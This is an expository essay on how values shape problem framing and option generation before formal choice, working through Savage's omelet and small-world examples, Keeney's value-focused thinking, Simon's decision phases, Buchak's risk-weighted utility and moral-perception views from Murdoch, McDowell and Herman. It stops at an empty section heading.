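# How values shape problem framing and option generation before a formal decision

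## What decision theory takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard modern form in the mid-twentieth century. Drawing on work by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and John von Neumann, he set out conditions under which a person's choices amount to weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The theory starts from a decision problem, which consists of the agent's options, the ways the world might be, and the outcome of each option in each case.

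Before any calculation, an agent has to put together the list of options and effects. It notices that there is something to decide, describes the situation in a particular way, thinks of a few options and overlooks others, and settles which effects matter enough to include. Researchers have studied this earlier work far less than the choice that follows it. Much of what they have written about it bears on how far an agent's values, meaning its standing commitments about what matters, shape the list.

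### Savage's omelet

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) explained the parts of a decision problem with an example. A man offers to finish making an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg may be rotten, and he must either use it in the omelet or waste it. Savage gave him three options: break the egg into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

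Savage called these acts; later writers mostly say options or alternatives. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Here there are two, since the egg is either good or rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and Savage's examples range from money and health to the well-being of others and the will of God. He then defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If f is the act of breaking the egg into the bowl, f(good) is a six-egg omelet and f(rotten) is no omelet and five good eggs ruined. Two acts that lead to the same consequence in every state are therefore the same act.

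Choosing takes two more ingredients. P(s) is the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u is a utility function, which gives each consequence a number, higher for consequences the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

The agent should choose the act that makes this sum largest. Savage attached no numbers to the omelet example, but suppose the man thinks the egg is 95 per cent likely to be good, counts one unit of utility for each egg that ends up in the omelet, and subtracts half a unit for having to wash a saucer.

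| Act | Egg good (0.95) | Egg rotten (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 6 | no omelet, five good eggs ruined: 0 | 5.7 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 5.5 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.45 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted: 5 | five-egg omelet: 5 | 5 |

Breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7, and breaking it into the saucer has 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 5.45, while throwing it away gives 5 whatever its condition. So he should break it into the bowl and accept a one-in-twenty chance of no omelet. If the probability that the egg is good were between 0.5 and 0.9, the saucer would be best, and below 0.5 he should throw the egg away. The utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged.

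The function u covers only consequences that somebody has described, and the formula applies only to acts that somebody has listed. If somebody adds a fourth act and fills in its consequences, the formula can evaluate it, but no calculation with the first three acts would have produced it. Savage hoped that allowing the man only three acts was not too great an oversimplification, but soon conceded that the list is inadequate for anyone who also wonders what the family will eat if a rotten egg spoils the omelet. He left it to judgment and experience to select such a "small world" from everything that might bear on a decision.

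### Values, utilities and fixed objectives

Even if a person's utilities already contain their values, those values may also affect which consequences are listed and which acts the person thinks of. For Savage, utility is a way of representing preference. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, then there are probabilities and utilities that reproduce those preferences. The postulates cover every way of attaching the listed consequences to the listed states, so the utility function u will rank some acts that the man in the kitchen never thought of. This ranking can help him only after he has thought of those acts, and only if their consequences were on the list.

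Some philosophers instead treat utility as a measure of how good outcomes really are, regardless of what anyone prefers. An advantage of this reading, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, is that the theory can then assess new choices. Bermúdez objects that the theory then cannot guide anybody, since people have access to the good only through their own beliefs about it. Even if his objection fails, outcomes must still be described before their goodness can be measured.

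In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defines values as principles used for evaluation. His examples include not exploiting the misfortune of others, being trustworthy, and putting safety before economy when buying a car. He also counts exact trade-offs as values, such as the judgment that laying off one person is as bad as putting ten on a four-day week. That judgment is close to being part of a utility function, but the rule against exploiting misfortune is not, because it isn't tied to a particular set of outcomes. Someone who holds the rule applies it to both a house purchase and a salary negotiation, and has to work out each time what would count as exploitation.

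Values also differ from fixed objectives, which are scores or goals set in advance to rank results. Keeney's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, gives an example. People who draw up air-pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants, while the people affected would bring up health, visibility and jobs if asked. The pollutant count is a fixed objective. It can guide a very effective search for ways to lower the count, such as cleaner fuel or better filters. It will not lead anyone to a warning system that keeps people with asthma indoors on bad days, because that would do a good deal for health without lowering the count.

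Keeney's main illustration of how values can guide someone who has no options yet is John, an invented student at the University of Wisconsin who wants to work for a few years before business school. In the first version of the story, John interviews with six firms that recruit on campus, gets three offers, hears of two more prospects back home, and picks from these five jobs, all defined by other people. In the second version, he begins with what he wants from those years: useful skills, a better idea of whether business school is for him, a better chance of getting in, and life in a different part of the country, which he decides means a large, mixed city near the ocean. He can then ask which firms in such cities do the kind of work he wants to learn, and how to get an offer from one of them, although none has come to campus. He is reasoning backwards from the features of a good outcome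 to things that would bring them about, which he could not do from a ranking of the five original jobs.

A standard of this kind also helps people decide when to stop looking. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon pointed out that a person who must search for alternatives can rarely work out whether another hour of searching would be worthwhile. He described a simpler procedure, satisficing, in which the person forms an aspiration for how good an alternative they ought to find and takes the first that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. An aspiration is narrower than a value, but it has to come from some view of what matters, and the searcher can hold it before finding any alternatives. In a passage that opens Spender's *Simon and Knight*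 (2024), Simon says more generally that reason needs "values to be achieved" as one of its inputs, both for discovering courses of action and for choosing between them.

Values are only one influence on the options people consider. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) write in *The Origins of Options* that goals influence where people search for options but do not fully define what they find. Much also depends on memory, surroundings and other people's habits. For example, John's wish to live by the ocean will not help him much if he has never heard of the firms there.

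### The work before the choice

Four steps come before the calculation, and the omelet table already reflects all of them. The man *noticed* that the sixth egg might be bad. He *stated the problem* as what to do with one egg rather than what to have for breakfast. He *generated options*, among them the saucer, the only one that lets him look at the egg before risking the other five. He *counted consequences*, including the washing-up, which is in the table because somebody minded it. In practice the steps overlap, and thinking of a new option often leads people to restate the problem.

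*The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960) gave the best-known division of decision making, into intelligence, design and choice. Intelligence, a word Simon borrowed from its military use, means looking for occasions that call for a decision. Design means inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one of them. Noticing and stating the problem belong roughly to intelligence, and generating options belongs to design. Counting consequences also begins in design, since Simon included analysis there, while expected utility belongs to choice. Later accounts often add a fourth phase, review, as in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008).

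Simon came to the subject by studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran them together, and the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims but continually quarrelled over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play. Simon had learned from economics books that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody had a way to measure this and their rough ideas of it were incompatible. The head of public works saw a playground as a physical facility that provided green space in a grey city, while his counterpart saw it as a social facility where children could play together with adults to help them. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect an organisation's goals to particular actions, they judge the actions by subordinate goals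 that they can connect to them, and that knowledge, experience, surroundings, self-interest and the wish for power all influence which subordinate goals they adopt.

The Milwaukee case shows two people framing one situation as different problems. It is weaker evidence that their values explain the difference, since the two men appeared to want the same things. A later study by Simon and Dearborn, which used businessmen's readings of a written company case, has the same limitation. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem in the case, while manufacturing executives mostly saw a problem of internal organisation. Simon attributed this to their business experience. A career may well shape what someone cares about, but the study did not separate the effects of experience from those of values.

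According to Simon, the classical model of choice requires decision makers to know all the alternatives, to know or be able to compute their consequences, to be certain how they will evaluate those consequences now and later, and to have a consistent measure for comparing them. Economists studied the search for alternatives, though many treated search costs as one more quantity to optimise. Organisational researchers mostly neglected how alternatives are designed. Alexander (1979), in *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts*, found that even long accounts of decision making covered the origin of alternatives in a sentence or two. He noted that even the best evaluation methods apply only to the alternatives one has. Good options are therefore necessary for a good decision, though not sufficient. More than thirty years later, Smaldino and Richerson made much the same complaint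 about psychology and neuroscience, where experimenters nearly always give subjects the options. They contrast this with someone walking into a restaurant, who could burst into song or nap on the floor but usually considers only where to sit.

### Whether values do shape the list, and whether they should

The descriptive claim is that an agent's values affect what it notices, how it states a problem, which options it thinks of and which consequences it counts. The normative claim is that they should, and neither claim implies the other. Keeney strongly defends the normative claim but doubts the descriptive one. He writes that values ought to drive decision making, but adds, "It is not even close to the way it is." In his view, nearly everyone starts from the alternatives already available, a habit he traces to a lifetime of ready-made choices, beginning with the red pajamas or the green ones.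 Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) give some support to this. The people they studied left out nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant to their own decision, so a person can sincerely hold a value and still fail to use it when listing objectives.

The descriptive claim could also be true even if the effect is bad. A strong commitment can focus someone's attention so much that they miss an easy way to get something else they care about just as much. Testing the descriptive claim would require comparing people who have different values but the same information and experience, to see whether they list different options. Testing the normative claim requires following decisions through to their results and judging those results by some standard. If the standard is the agent's own values, starting from those values has an advantage, though the effort of the extra thinking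 still counts against it. Keeney acknowledges this effort and expects the benefits to outweigh it.

The evidence for that expectation is suggestive. Bond and colleagues cite work by Paul Nutt in which organisations that considered more criteria made better decisions. They also cite a study by Leon in which value-focused thinking gave people a more inclusive picture of their decision, though such a picture does not guarantee a better decision. John is a hypothetical student, and Keeney only predicts that he would get superior job offers.

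Writers also disagree about how values should be used. Alexander argues that goals and the design of options should inform each other freely, but that judgment of the options should wait, because early evaluation can eliminate valuable ones before anyone has developed them. This is compatible with Keeney's "values first" if values are used to suggest options, but not if they are used to screen options at the same time. Alexander's evidence is thin. It consists of three cases, including American policy in Vietnam and the siting of a third London airport, and he declines to generalise from them. He also reports that one of the few systematic studies of complex decisions found that options were designed and evaluated together, and that some planning experts recommend working that way.

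## Cutting a manageable decision problem out of a larger one

Savage's omelet table has only two states and three acts because he left almost everything else out. He thought people can apply his theory only to problems they have simplified in this way, and later in *The Foundations of Statistics* he tried to work out when it is safe to cut a problem down.

### Look before you leap

Savage replaced the act of breaking the egg into the bowl with several acts that specify what the family eats if the omelet is spoiled, such as breaking the egg and having toast in case of disaster, or breaking it and taking the family to a nearby restaurant. A series of decisions then becomes one choice, made at the start, of a plan that covers every contingency. He summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it."

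Following the first proverb all the way would mean imagining every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in minute detail and under every possible state of the world, and choosing one today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything remotely like it. He wrote that even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan this way, however narrowly one reasonably restricts the states and acts.

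Savage still built his theory on the proverb "look before you leap." He argued that people who cross their bridges one at a time are limiting their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap within it. The theory therefore applies only after somebody has chosen the small world, and Savage admitted that he was "unable to formulate criteria" for choosing it. He doubted anyone could state complete and sharp principles, though he noted that everybody has a lot of practice at making this choice and people agree about it fairly well.

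### How a small world is built

A smaller world, in Savage's sense, neglects some distinctions between the states of a larger one without dropping any states. Suppose a box holds twelve eggs, one brown and the rest white, and each egg is either good or rotten. The box then has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. A person who cares only about the brown egg treats the 2,048 states in which it is rotten as a single state. The white eggs may still be rotten, but the description no longer records whether they are. Savage thought that, in principle, using the larger of two worlds does no harm. He was tempted to use the whole history of the universe every time, but found that idea too vague to work with, and small worlds are simpler.

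Savage returned to the subject with what he called an extreme idealisation, in which a person makes only one decision, how to live. The *grand world* is the complete description of everything that could bear on that decision. Savage spoke of it "tongue in cheek" and used it to describe what a satisfactory small problem would look like.

His example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or go without a car. The simplest analysis treats the result of each choice as certain. But the convertible is more fragile, a drawback worth accepting only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. He would want neither car if he expected illness in the family to cause a financial emergency, and he would be glad to own almost anything durable if he feared high inflation. The outcomes Jones has in mind, such as having the convertible,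 are really gambles on many further events.

Savage defined this formally. A small world divides the states of the grand world into groups, with each state in exactly one group (a partition). Each group is one small-world state. A small-world consequence is a grand-world act, because "getting the convertible" leads to different final results in different states of the grand world. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state. To find out what such an act gives Jones in a particular grand-world state, one finds the group that contains the state, looks up the consequence the act assigns to that group, and works out how that consequence would turn out in that state. Savage also required Jones to rank small-world acts exactly as he ranks the corresponding grand-world acts.

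### Jones and the lottery tickets

To show how a small world can go wrong, Savage imagined Jones choosing between lottery tickets whose prizes include the two cars. Savage gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. The sedan is worth 5 units of utility to Jones whatever happens. The convertible is worth 9 if he gets his warm holiday and 2 if he does not. The chance of a dry summer is 0.5. Jones's chance of the holiday is 0.8 if the summer is dry and zero otherwise.

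| Grand-world event | Probability | Sedan | Convertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry summer, holiday | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Dry summer, no holiday | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Wet summer, no holiday | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | | 5 | 4.8 |

If Jones is only buying a car, he can ignore the weather without losing anything. He can reduce the last column to its average, 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, and buy the sedan.

Now suppose somebody offers Jones a choice of two tickets. If the summer is dry, one gets him a sedan and the other gets him a convertible. If it is wet, both are worth 0. He sets up a small world with two states, dry and wet, and uses the values he already has for the cars. The sedan ticket comes to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the convertible ticket to 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4, so he takes the sedan ticket. But in a dry summer the convertible would be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 to him, which makes its ticket worth 0.5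 × 7.6 = 3.8, so he has given up 1.3 units. His numbers were all correct for deciding which car to buy, but he should not have used 4.8 for a ticket that delivers the convertible only in a dry summer, when he is likely to have a use for it.

According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992), Savage's axioms show that maximising expected utility is rational when the model includes every uncertainty, but people decide in small worlds, which leave some uncertainties out, and the axioms alone do not guarantee that maximising expected utility is rational there.

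Earlier in the book, Savage discussed a similar case, in which a person about to go on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit until they learn that the picnic will not be near water. Savage answered that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning the bathing suit. Jones can likewise list "convertible with holiday" and "convertible without holiday" as separate consequences, which gives the ticket a value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. But a convertible on holiday is still a gamble, because how it turns out depends on breakdowns, illness and the company. Savage concluded that a consequence is an idealisation that people can perhaps never approximate well.

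### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

A small world is a *microcosm* if it satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates and gives the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. Savage called it a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies the postulates but may give different probabilities or utilities. Three of the postulates hold automatically in any small world as he defined it, so only four need checking. Jones's preferences violate one of those four, which requires that learning about an event never reverses the ranking of two consequences. He prefers the sedan to the convertible overall, but would prefer the convertible if he knew the summer would be dry. His small world is therefore not even a pseudo-microcosm. He might discover the problem by asking himself which car he would want in each kind of summer.

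A pseudo-microcosm is harder to detect. Suppose that the only prizes are the convertible and nothing. Suppose also that some tickets depend on a spinner that has no connection with the weather or the holiday, so that the organisers can offer any odds they like. Jones prefers the convertible to nothing in every kind of summer, and all the postulates hold. Savage worked out the probabilities that a person's choices would then reveal. If h is the better consequence, g the worse one and B an event in the small world, the revealed probability of B is

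Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Here P is the probability the person actually gives to the event B, E(h − g) is the average difference in worth between the two consequences, and E(h − g | B) is that average if B happens. For a dry summer, Q = 0.5 × 7.6 / 4.8, or about 0.79. Someone who inferred Jones's beliefs from his choices of ticket would conclude that he thinks a dry summer 79 per cent likely, when he thinks it 50 per cent likely. They would be counting part of his liking for the car in dry weather as a belief about the weather.

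Jones can also mislead himself. If he uses his honest probability of 0.5 for a dry summer, he values the dry-summer ticket at 2.4 and prefers a ticket that wins a convertible on 60 per cent of spins, which is worth 0.6 × 4.8 = 2.88. But the dry-summer ticket is worth 3.8, so he should prefer it. This time, asking himself which prize he would want in each kind of summer would not reveal the mistake.

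Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm are always right and that only the probabilities can be wrong. The probabilities are right too if

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

for every event B in the small world that has some chance of happening. In words, no such event changes how much better one consequence is than another on average. A lottery with numbered tickets in a drum meets this condition, since the number drawn makes no difference to what a car is worth to anybody, apart from deciding who wins it. In most other cases, checking the condition means consulting the grand world, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage found this unsatisfactory. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but he called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

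He gave no argument that such mistakes are rare, and the example suggests they may be fairly common, because it requires only a link between the weather and holidays and a car that is more fun on holiday.

### When coarse descriptions do no harm

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the theory is *partition invariant*: it gives the same answer however finely one divides up the possibilities. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that the utility of each coarse outcome only has to equal the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it covers. The convertible's average utility is 7.6 in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, so its expected utility is again 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.8. If the prize is valued at 7.6, the ticket is worth 3.8, and Jones can leave holidays out of the decision problem.

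This is correct, but it assumes that Jones has the right average for each state. Savage's framework makes that awkward because it gives each consequence the same utility in every state. The convertible cannot be worth 7.6 in one state and 2 in another unless Jones lists it as two different consequences. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* explains that their framework starts from propositions the agent can entertain, instead of separating states from acts. "I have a convertible and the summer is dry" is one such proposition, and it can have its own value.

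To find an average such as 7.6, Jones still has to think about the probability of the holiday and how much he would enjoy the car with and without the holiday, which are the details he hoped to leave out. He could instead imagine owning the convertible in a dry summer and roughly guess how good that would be, but the guess will be about right only if the holiday occurs to him. Partition invariance shows that he loses nothing by writing the problem down coarsely after thinking it through in detail, but it does not show that he can think about it coarsely from the start.

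Some theories of rational choice are not partition invariant at all. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility for people who care about how widely an option's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², under which a one-in-three chance of an improvement gets a weight of only one-ninth. Thoma and Weisberg apply this to a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is

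0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two lower outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 1 has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4, so the merged gamble gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. Its value is

1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Describing the same gamble more coarsely has lowered its value. A different number for the merged outcome wouldn't solve the problem, because under a risk-weighted theory the right number depends on the rest of the gamble. Here 3/8 would give the right total, but if the third outcome were −1 instead of 2, the number would have to be 1/4.

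Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to final outcomes, described finely enough to include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this weakens the case for the theory, which rests on small-world examples. The most famous is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. Buchak's theory allows it if $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million then scores 1 and the first gamble 0.9901, while the 10 per cent chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

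In the grand world, however, the million guarantees nothing, since a rich person can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg represented this by spreading each prize's utility in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, which they consider generously small. This reversed the first preference. The gamble scored about 0.900 and the "safe" million about 0.887, so the theory favoured the gamble, as expected utility does. They could recover the usual pattern by narrowing the spread to 0.1 and making the person slightly more averse to risk. But that person would have to be almost certain that bad luck in the rest of their life would never cancel out what they gained from the million. Thoma and Weisberg tried only some ways of modelling the grand world, and they accept that a more plausible version might succeed.

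A defender of Buchak's theory could say that people may decide for themselves how much detail is relevant. Edward McClennen held a view of this kind, on which the agent's choice of horizon determines which outcomes count as final. Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's advice would then depend heavily on framing. Someone who ignores interest rates and disease when offered the million will presumably care about both in other decisions. For someone who maximises expected utility, a badly chosen horizon leads to bad estimates. On McClennen's view, choosing a horizon also settles the person's aims, so two people with the same tastes and beliefs could rationally choose differently because they set different horizons.

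### Whether the grand world is the right standard

Savage judged a small world by how well it matches the grand world. Several later writers doubt that it has to match anything.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds, and that economists are wrong to treat it as the rational way to decide in all circumstances. He reports Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage did use both expressions in his book, but more narrowly. He called planning a whole life at once "utterly ridiculous", and said the proverb "Look before you leap" is "preposterous" when carried to extremes. Binmore's conclusion is still reasonable, because nobody can use the theory without first surveying the possibilities. But Savage also wrote that the idea of a single grand decision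 had guided his whole argument. He thought the theory held in an idealised grand world, and he worried about whether it would hold in small ones.

Binmore bases his view on what people have to do before the axioms apply to them. When Allais put his problem to Savage in Paris, Savage gave inconsistent answers, then revised them until they were consistent. Binmore thinks Savage expected everyone to work this way, starting with snap judgments, asking what they would believe if they learned various things, and adjusting their opinions until everything fits. The theory describes the finished opinions but not what Binmore calls the "massaging" that produced them. Nobody can do this massaging for information they cannot imagine. Newton, for example, could not have prepared for the discovery that speeds close to that of light do not simply add together. Binmore argues that after a surprise like that,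 a sensible person thinks again instead of mechanically updating old probabilities.

*Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world large if it has some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them. It also says that a game is a small world almost by definition. This fits poorly with Savage's remark that planning a game of chess is beyond human power. The rules of chess describe it completely, but nobody can survey all the ways of playing it. So even with a complete description, a person may be unable to consider every possibility before acting.

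Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct their probabilities and preferences, and the small worlds in which they make these judgments, while they are thinking about a decision. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the person's situation to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. For example, Jones's position is very like a gambler's if a drum decides which car he gets, but much less so if the weather does. Shafer also thinks that evidence about how people behave can undermine Savage's recommendations, because he believes Savage's argument relied on assumptions that experiments had refuted.

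Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, drops the grand world as a standard and asks how far people trust their own small one. He quotes a letter in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that an ultimate analysis of consequences "probably" does not exist. In Modica's model, people who suspect they have overlooked something value an act that promises the same result in every listed state somewhere between that result and a neutral point. The more they trust their description of the problem, the closer the act's value is to that of the result. If the neutral point is 5 and the level of trust is 0.75, an act that promises 9 is worth 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8, and one that promises 1 is worth 2. These people know that their description may be incomplete, but they don't know what is missing. Later theories of awareness growth address what happens when they discover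 it.

The philosopher Brian Kim goes further in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (2012), arguing that people have no preferences about the grand world for their small-world preferences to match. The grand world's states and consequences are too complicated for anybody to understand, and people can't prefer one thing to another if they understand neither. In chess, a best strategy exists even if nobody can compute it, but Kim argues that no standard makes one plan for a whole life the best.

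Kim also considers whether a person could use a description that is simple enough to understand but detailed enough that adding to it would change nothing. His example is Carl, who can spend an inheritance on a trip to the Maldives or invest it in the hope of paying for an expedition to Everest. Carl prefers to invest, but then realises that the investment depends on the stock market, and that he might get to Everest without reaching the summit, which could be worse for him than not going. Either thought could change his mind, and Kim believes that any description a person can understand is open to surprises of this kind.

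Kim may be asking for too much stability, since he wants beliefs and desires to stay the same as well as preferences. A decision-maker only needs the best available option to stay the best. If the sedan were worth 8 to Jones instead of 5, it would beat the convertible by 8 to 4.8 as a purchase and by 4 to 3.8 as a ticket, with the holiday taken into account. He could safely have ignored the holiday in both cases, even though it changes the convertible ticket's value.

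### Which distinctions are worth drawing

A person's values affect which distinctions they judge worth drawing, as Savage's condition for a microcosm shows. The condition fails when an event in the small world is linked to a further fact that changes how much better one consequence is than another. The link is a matter of belief, but how much the fact matters depends on what the person cares about.

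Suppose Jones has a neighbour, Smith, who agrees with him about the weather and has the same chance of a holiday. She wants a car only for driving to work, and a convertible is worth 4.8 to her wherever she takes it. A ticket that wins her a convertible if the summer is dry is worth 2.4 to her in both the small world and the grand world. She can therefore describe the decision with two states and lose nothing, while Jones loses 1.3 units by using the same description. They have the same information, so the difference comes entirely from what they value.

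Kim gives a more detailed account of how values could narrow a larger decision problem. In his view, a person adopts a goal for the decision at hand, and the goal determines which of their standing values are relevant. Those values determine which consequences to list. The person then includes the states that affect which of those consequences will happen, along with any other states that are evidence about them. Someone who wants to get home quickly should consider whether there will be traffic, and therefore whether there is a sporting event in town.

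Kim's longer example is a runner who has not trained enough for a marathon and decides to finish if they can avoid lasting injury. This goal makes success and health relevant. The runner may finish or not, and may end up healthy, in temporary pain or permanently injured, which gives six consequences. The goal also settles some conflicts between the two values. For example, finishing in temporary pain is better than stopping in good health.

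According to Kim, a goal makes a person's desires stable because nothing outside the goal counts. A decision problem can therefore be stable even when the goal is badly chosen. If Jones decides to think only about getting to work reliably, he will never have to reconsider, and he will miss the holiday that would have made the convertible worth having. He still has his values and could have used them to find a better goal, but Kim's account of the later steps does not cover which goal he should adopt. Such a goal is closer to a fixed objective than to a value, since it sets the standard for a single decision.

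Kim argues that people can often judge whether a distinction is worth drawing before they draw it, because they can tell that something is missing without working out the larger problem. Jones can suspect that his small world leaves something out without knowing the figure of 7.6, as long as he remembers that he wants the convertible for holidays and that holidays depend on the weather. Someone who keeps in mind why they want a thing is more likely to notice when its worth depends on a condition they have left out. However, values cannot help people notice links they know nothing about. If Jones had no idea that his holiday depended on a dry summer, caring more about the holiday would not have improved his choice of ticket.

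These arguments show where values ought to affect a small world, but they are not evidence that people's values do. Savage's few remarks about actual practice could even count against it. He believed that people with very different values mostly agree about what to leave out. If so, shared experience may influence those choices more than individual values do. But he offered no evidence for this agreement, and his examples were mostly eggs, cars and picnics, where people's values may not differ much.

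## What an agent notices and how it states the problem

Jones could suspect that his small world left something out only because he remembered why he wanted the convertible. People rarely search a situation for everything relevant to what they care about. Instead, a few facts draw their attention. Salience is the degree to which a feature draws attention, and several moral philosophers have argued that people's values affect what is salient to them before they make any choice.

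### Seeing what a situation calls for

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people who disagree morally often differ in what they see before they choose. She was opposing a view she found in the philosophy of the 1950s, especially in the work of R. M. Hare. On that view, the moral life is a series of choices, and people who disagree choose differently given the same facts, which anyone who looks can see. "I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). Panizza (2020) explains in *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* that Murdoch meant "see" in a moral sense. Seeing clearly takes imagination and effort, so people are partly responsible for which facts they have in view when they choose.

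Murdoch's example is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law noisy, undignified and juvenile, but always treats her impeccably. Then she wonders whether she has been snobbish or jealous, and looks again. In time she comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch stipulates that the mother-in-law's behaviour never changes, and allows that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died. If the mother-in-law has still done something morally worthwhile, she did it by looking again rather than by acting differently. Murdoch also allows that she may be deluding herself. The example supports the view that attention matters morally, but it doesn't show that people who care more see more accurately.

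David Wiggins applied a similar idea to practical reasoning in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975). He argued that the relevant features of a situation may not be obvious, and that finding them can take imagination as well as observation. On his account, a wise person considers as many of the relevant concerns as the decision's importance warrants. John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), where he described virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. He argued that nobody can write down a kind person's knowledge as rules for a stranger to apply mechanically, because there will always be cases where following the rules would plainly be unkind. Much of that knowledge must therefore lie in seeing which fact matters in the case at hand. McDowell also held that such a fact can silence competing considerations, which bears on how people rule options out.

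Barbara Herman, a Kantian, thinks that rules guide moral perception. Kant's test for an action applies to its maxim, the agent's own statement of what they propose to do and why. If the statement leaves out the fact that the action deceives somebody, the test cannot detect the deceit. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), Herman concluded that agents must already know which features to include. She called this knowledge "rules of moral salience", which people acquire in their upbringing. The rules pick out features that need moral attention without settling what to do about them. For example, a person might learn that deceiving someone calls for justification, but still have to judge whether a particular deceit is justified. In another essay, Herman imagined someone who wants to help a stranger struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. If they notice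 only that the stranger needs help, they may end up assisting a thief.

Particularists deny that moral perception depends on rules, and Tsu gives a limited defence of their position. The dispute matters most in unfamiliar situations. If upbringing fixes what a person finds salient, they may miss a kind of harm that nobody taught them to look for. But perception without rules may do no better. People often face new conflicts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, moral perception is an inadequate guide in them. Vaccarino Bremner finds a middle position in Kant's account of reflective judgment, in which a detail that fits no existing principle can lead a person to revise their principles.

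Philosophers also disagree about how literally to take the talk of seeing. On a strong view, people perceive wrongness or kindness itself, much as they perceive colour. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, defend the weaker view that attention tends to go to morally relevant facts, such as somebody wincing in pain, and that changes in what people attend to can change their moral judgments. They illustrate moral sensitivity with an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, in which Joan is sitting on a subway train where a woman is standing with two full shopping bags. Joan is sharply aware of the woman's discomfort, while the passenger beside her barely registers the woman at all. On the weaker view, Joan only has to notice the discomfort, without perceiving a moral property, and it may then occur to her to offer her seat.

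### Two people in a waiting room

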